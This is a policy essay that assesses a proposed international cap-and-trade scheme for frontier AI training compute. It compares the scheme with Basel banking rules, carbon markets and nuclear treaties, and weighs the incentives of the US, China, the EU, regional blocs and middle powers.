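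Basel standards have no such legal basis. Under its charter, the Basel Committee decides by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force. Each member enacts the standards through its own rule-making and is reviewed by the others. The Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* is a public dashboard that uses colour codes to show which members are behind. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* points out that countries outside the Committee often adopt its standards.

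This arrangement can be very slow. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reported that disagreement over the level of the floor delayed the 2017 agreement by a year. Members were supposed to apply it from January 2022, but the start date was later postponed to January 2023. By September 2025 the floor was in effect in about 80 percent of the 27 member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee (2025).

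The United States was not among them. American regulators proposed rules to complete the Basel reforms in July 2023 but did not finalise them. In March 2026 they proposed a new package, which the Federal Reserve estimated would modestly reduce the capital in the banking system (*Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). On 1 December the Fed's head of supervision told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). Britain postponed its own rules to January 2027 to see what the Americans would do (JD Supra, *Prudential regulation in 2026*). Other governments would have even more reason to wait for the United States on AI, because so many of the leading developers are American.

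Christoph does not say which institution a compute scheme should copy. Judging by the institutions' records, the Basel model is probably more plausible. It requires no treaty or shared court, and both the United States and China already belong to the Basel Committee. It can also start small. In 1987, after a wider effort had stalled, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England published an agreement on bank capital, and the first Basel accord followed a year later. AI regulators could similarly agree on how to count compute, how to set multipliers and when to accept one another's audits.

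But a Basel-style agreement probably could not deliver a worldwide cap. Capital rules set a ratio, so one country's banks can grow without limiting another's. A cap fixes a total, so giving one country more permits leaves fewer for the others. The EU had national caps until 2013, and a compute agreement would probably start with them too. The world total would then be whatever those caps added up to.

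### Why compute is not like carbon

Christoph warns against pushing the comparison with carbon too far, since "compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, so a cap on emissions also limits the damage, regardless of who buys the allowances. A unit of compute might go into a weather model or into a system that helps people build weapons, so a permit sale between developers can change the danger even if total compute stays the same.

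The multiplier is meant to correct for this. The EU carbon market uses something similar when it counts a tonne of nitrous oxide as more than 260 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That number comes from measurements of how much heat each gas traps and how long it stays in the air. No comparable science exists for converting one developer's compute into another's.

Relocation is also a greater danger with compute. A steelworks that leaves Europe to avoid the carbon price can do the same climate damage from its new location, but a developer that moves a training run abroad may escape safety evaluations as well as the permit price. The EU has begun to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making some goods. This works for steel because it has to cross a border to be sold there, whereas a dangerous model can do harm in a country where nobody sells it.

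### The same model used for efficiency

The effects of a permit scheme depend heavily on what it rewards. Bornstein and Bedi's "AI Cap-and-Trade" would reward companies for using less energy. It exempts training because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all AI computing would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research", whereas Christoph would cap training runs.

Their regulator gives out allowances for free, to discourage companies from moving abroad:

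allowances = computing output × energy benchmark × assistance factor

Suppose a company performs 100 units of computing, the benchmark allows one unit of power for each, and the assistance factor is 1. The company receives 100 allowances. If its chips need only 0.8 units of power per unit of computing, it uses 80 allowances and can sell the other 20. The amount it earns doesn't depend on whether its model is used for tutoring or for crime.

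Bornstein and Bedi also prove that a company would compute less under their scheme. In their model, better performance requires more computing, with diminishing returns that depend on a number *k*. If each operation costs *a*, the company's best choice is (*k*/*a*)<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup> operations. An allowance price of *b* per operation changes this to (*k*/(*a* + *b*))<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>, which is always smaller. If *k* is 1 and *b* equals *a*, the company computes 29 percent less. But in the proof they assume the company's allowances are fixed. Under their formula, a company that computes more receives more allowances, which weakens both the incentive to cut back and the cap itself.

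The assistance factor is the closest thing in their scheme to Christoph's multiplier. A regulator can lower it for companies that use dirty energy or broke the rules the year before, and could presumably lower it for poor safety too. But the effect would be weaker, because a company with a low factor starts with fewer allowances but pays the same market price as everyone else for each additional one. Under Christoph's scheme, a developer with poor safeguards pays more for every extra unit of compute.

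## What the proposals offer different states, and what stands in the way

Christoph wants the permit scheme to attract countries that train no frontier models, as well as to discipline the companies that do. He calls much of the world a "price taker" in AI because it relies on a few countries for chips and cloud services. Economists use the term for a buyer too small to influence the price. He proposes that permit auctions help pay for auditors in price-taking countries, and that coalitions of countries accept one another's audits.

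### Who would pay for the auditors

Christoph would spend auction revenue on "audit capacity, evaluation infrastructure and safety-relevant public goods" in countries that lack them. The summary above his article also mentions "AI infrastructure", which could cost far more, because a large data centre costs billions of dollars while a testing laboratory needs specialists and some rented chips.

In the earlier example, 80 permits at $2 million each would raise $160 million a year. That is less than the $200 million that the Nairobi policy organisation Lawyers Hub and France's development agency want for an Africa AI Governance Capacity Fund, according to iAfrica (2026). But the example covers only about $1.1 billion of training compute. If developers spent $10 billion a year on covered runs and permits added the same 14 percent to the cost, auctions would raise about $1.4 billion.

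The money would go first to the government that held the auction. For many leading developers, that would be the US government, and Congress would have to vote to spend the money abroad. Even EU members keep most of their carbon revenue in national budgets. An agreement could reserve a share in advance, and a tenth of $1.4 billion would pay for many auditors. Christoph does not propose a share or say who would allocate it.

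Auditors would not give a country much leverage by themselves. An evaluator in Jakarta might find that a model gives dangerous answers in Indonesian that its developer never tested for. If the developer ignores the finding, Indonesia can ban the model, but then Indonesians can't use it. Indonesia would have more leverage if the finding raised the developer's multiplier in the country where the developer trains its models, but that country would have to accept Indonesia's audit.

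### Accepting one another's audits

Christoph's argument for mutual recognition is that it makes compliance easier for responsible developers. If five countries each require a $5 million evaluation, a developer pays $25 million, but only $5 million if the other four accept the first country's evaluation.

Developers may shop for a lenient evaluator. A multiplier of 1.25 instead of 1.5 saves Firm B $20 million a year, so B will go to whichever member is most likely to grant it, and a member that wants the business has a reason to be lenient. The coalition could set minimum standards and inspect its members' evaluators. It could also start by recognising only the factual parts of an audit, such as compute records and security inspections, and let each country set its own multiplier.

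Mutual recognition can take a long time even when the subject is well understood. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement only began operating in November 2017. Both sides had experienced inspectors from the start, which AI regulators lack.

Countries may not need identical rules, however. Turobov (2026), in *Pragmatic Pluralism*, analysed 327 documents from the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The Bennett School (2025), the Cambridge policy school behind the study, reports that regional bodies reach similar accountability outcomes by different means. This finding is encouraging for mutual recognition, but the documents are official policies and press releases, which are better evidence of what governments intend than of how well their oversight works.

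Governments also want different things from an audit. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that the United States, China, the EU and the middle powers have broadly the same objectives, including fundamental rights, innovation and national security, but prioritise them differently. A European evaluator might fail a model for discrimination that an American evaluator wasn't asked to look for. Governments will probably agree more easily on a narrow list of severe risks, such as models helping with biological weapons.

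### A developer that trains elsewhere

Christoph does not discuss what happens if a developer trains in a country outside the coalition. If Firms A and B could both rent chips in such a country, where compute costs 15 percent more but requires no permits, moving 40 units of training there would cost either firm an extra $84 million. Firm A, which has strong safeguards, would stay because it would save only $60 million in permits. Firm B would save $120 million and leave, so the scheme would lose the developer that most needs regulation.

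As B leaves, demand for permits falls and their price drops to about $1.4 million, where training costs B the same at home or abroad. The extra cost of training abroad puts a ceiling on the permit price. The lower price also weakens the reward for safety, since B's improvement from 1.5 to 1.25 is now worth $14 million instead of $20 million. If compute abroad costs no more than at home, permits are worth nothing. Tightening the cap doesn't help, because B can move any training that doesn't fit under the cap abroad.

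*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* treats regulatory arbitrage, or moving to escape rules, as one of four reasons for states to govern AI together. It finds strong benefits from joint oversight of compute providers.

One remedy is to require permits for every model sold in the coalition, wherever the developer trained it. If B refused to open its foreign records, the regulator could assume a high figure for its compute, much as the EU's carbon border charge uses default values when importers lack data. B would then owe at least $120 million whether or not it opened its records, and would pay if access to the coalition's market was worth more than that. The United States or the EU could probably rely on this, but a group of small economies could not. The rule would not cover a developer that used its model only internally.

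Belfield would act earlier, by restricting the supply of chips. His "NPT for AI", named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. B would then have trouble finding an unregulated data centre large enough for its run. But this requires the cooperation of the United States and the few other places that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. The United States already uses chip exports as a policy tool. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country over the internet.

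### The regional blocs

Christoph and two co-authors, Lipcsey and Kgomo, also proposed a route that starts from regional organisations, in a commentary for the Equiano Institute. This account relies on a short summary of the commentary by PipFoweraker, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, dated 27 March 2025. According to PipFoweraker, they argue that existing blocs can combine their strengths, with the EU providing regulatory leadership, the African Union inclusive AI development and ASEAN supply-chain resilience.

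In a comment on Otto (2025), *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, PipFoweraker endorsed the bloc strategy as a possible way for other states to influence the United States and China. The treaty Otto presents would need both countries to be effective, but they see each other as competitors and have become less willing to accept binding commitments. Otto replied that the strategy was an "interesting approach".

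The three blocs have about a third of the world's people, but the EU accounts for roughly three-quarters of their combined economic output. Any threat to restrict AI companies' sales would therefore depend mostly on the EU. Yet by the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the EU was signalling a move towards deregulation, according to GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg.

Cooperation between the blocs has also been limited. When African and European leaders met in November 2025, they reaffirmed their commitment to digital infrastructure and trustworthy AI. But Musoni and Mabika, in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, note that the leaders did not agree on a unified framework for governing AI.

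ASEAN's role is the least convincing source of influence. Malaysia and other members assemble and test many of the world's chips, so the bloc matters to the supply chain. But making that chain resilient keeps chips flowing to the leading developers. To put pressure on Washington or Beijing, ASEAN would have to threaten to interrupt the flow, which would badly hurt its own industry. The Bennett School sees the bloc's strength in bringing the United States, China and India together on ASEAN's terms. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* goes further, arguing that blocs like ASEAN are moving fast enough to establish effective rules. But ASEAN's guide on AI governance is voluntary, so developers can ignore it without penalty.

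### The United States

Christoph's permit article does not mention the United States, although the scheme depends on it more than on any other country. The US government would collect much of the auction revenue, and if China joined, the scheme would also limit its main rival. In return, it would have to accept a cap that restricts American companies more than any others, and would probably have to let foreign evaluators influence what those companies pay.

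Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry because it hosts so many of the largest companies. The Paris summit supports this view. By GIGA's count, 62 countries signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined to sign.

But the US government has become more willing to control frontier models at home. The executive order of June 2026 disclaimed mandatory licensing, yet by October a Lawfare article was describing the administration's framework as a "de facto AI model licensing system". The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. This shift makes a domestic permit scheme more plausible than it looked in June, but it does not make an international one much more likely, because a national licence gives Washington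 control it does not have to share.

### China

China is also absent from Christoph's article. China would gain a say over American training runs and perhaps some relief from the race. The obstacle is how to divide the cap. Suppose American developers use 80 units of compute and Chinese developers use 20, and the two governments want to reduce the total to 90. If each cuts by a tenth, the United States keeps 72 units and China keeps 18, which preserves the American lead. If each gets 45, the United States loses 35 units and China can more than double its training. Trading permits does not solve this, because neither government is likely to let its companies sell frontier training capacity to the other side.

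Another article in Lawfare argues that China will not accept a "pacing" deal, one that slows AI development on both sides, if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. In response, the article proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade. American chip policy already aims to keep China behind. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes the Biden-era controls as an attempt to maximize the US compute advantage, and suggests holding that advantage at a fixed, favourable level instead. Beijing would have good reason to see a compute cap as another way to keep China behind.

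Either government would also want proof that the other was complying. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify it. War on the Rocks draws a lesson from the 1963 nuclear test ban, whose negotiators wanted to ban all tests but left out underground ones because checking for them would have required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement might likewise cover large data centres and leave out whatever is hard to inspect, such as military projects.

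The two governments at least talk about AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). AI was on the agenda again when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponisation and "runaway AI" as risks that needed the leaders' attention, Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports.

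In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. In October, however, American analysts were still debating how to get a pacing deal, and a shared cap would be harder to agree on than guidelines.

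The Townhall column describes an exchange between its author and a counterpart in Beijing. The author said that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans tend to cite arms control as a model of prudent cooperation, but a Chinese official may see it as an agreement that the eventual loser signed.

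### The EU and the middle powers

The EU would give up relatively little because it already regulates large models and has few frontier developers that would need permits. It would gain most if other countries accepted audits done to European standards, since American companies could then satisfy several governments by complying with EU rules. Christoph's article does not discuss what the EU would want from a compute scheme, though the Equiano commentary gives the EU the lead on regulation.

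Christoph writes that, for middle powers and emerging economies, revenue and mutual recognition would reduce "the false choice" between ungoverned dependence and an unrealistic pursuit of self-sufficiency. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across all the technology AI needs, and should not try to cut themselves off. It also warns that dependence exposes their economies and politics to decisions made elsewhere.

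These countries would have to buy few permits, though as price takers they might pay higher prices if developers passed on the cost. Their interests also differ, since a country with cheap energy and plenty of chips could earn more by staying outside the coalition and hosting Firm B than it would receive from an audit fund. Christoph's offer better suits countries with no prospect of hosting frontier training.

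Middle powers have options besides joining a permit coalition. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, advise them to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that takes this advice will want access to the best models soon and cheaply, and may see a cap on training as a threat. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends small partnerships built on complementary strengths. This is closer to Christoph's approach, and a few countries could use such partnerships to begin recognising one another's audits without waiting for a global cap.

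China is courting many of the same countries. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share Chinese AI technology and experience with developing countries. Christoph's scheme would have to compete with that offer, which comes without a cap on compute. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) treats the organization as an emerging part of a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, warns that competition among American, Chinese and UN-led governance models is narrowing the choices of states with limited capacity by pushing them to align with a bloc.

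### Nuclear models and their limits

The nuclear treaty that inspired Belfield's proposal let five states keep their weapons, while the others gave up the right to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. International inspectors check mainly the states that gave up weapons. Christoph's scheme puts the burden on the leading countries, which would pay for permits while other countries received money. That is arguably fairer, but it is harder to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union backed the nuclear treaty partly because it stopped other countries from catching up.

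A common objection to all such designs is that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology. A state that gives up compute may lose medical research and economic growth as well as military strength, while giving up a warhead affects little besides military strength. Christoph's scheme partly avoids this problem because it caps only high-stakes training runs and leaves ordinary uses of AI alone. Inspectors have counted nuclear material for decades, even though it too has civilian uses.

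Nuclear inspectors can rely on a stable number. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure doesn't change much because it depends on physics. A compute limit would have to fall as training methods improve, so a treaty would need a body that could revise the limit without a new negotiation each time, and states are reluctant to grant that power.

Other proposals don't use a price. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and halt dangerous advances, while people keep access to current, safe AI. The treaty Otto describes would let training above a compute threshold continue under audit, but national AI safety institutes could have it paused if they judged the risk unacceptable.

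The choice between these designs and Christoph's depends largely on the harm one expects. If society can absorb the damage from a bad training run, it makes sense to charge companies for the risk and let them find the cheapest way to reduce it. If one run could end in human extinction, no permit price would cover the damage, and a regulator needs the power to stop the run. Christoph has not proposed such a power, though he could add one to his scheme.

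### The window and the crisis

Christoph thinks governments have two to three years from February 2026 to act. He argues that export controls, industrial policy and record investment are reshaping the supply of compute, and that reform will become much harder once capability is more concentrated. He gives no evidence for the two-to-three-year estimate. His reasoning is plausible, though, because companies that have spent more on data centres have more reason to fight a cap. Most of the period falls within President Trump's current term, which ends in January 2029.

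Chatham House calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" at present and suggests that durable governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the burden of coordinating. Two earlier cases give this view some support. Central banks set up the Basel Committee in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left foreign banks unpaid. The IAEA gained wider inspection powers after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991.

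Neither crisis produced rules quickly. The first Basel accord on capital came 14 years after Herstatt failed, and the IAEA's board approved the model for the new inspection powers in 1997. After an AI disaster, governments would act faster if they already had trained evaluators, agreed ways to count compute and some experience accepting one another's audits. A few willing countries could start on all of this within Christoph's window, without the United States or China. They would need other funding, because the cap would raise no auction revenue until a government with large developers adopted it.
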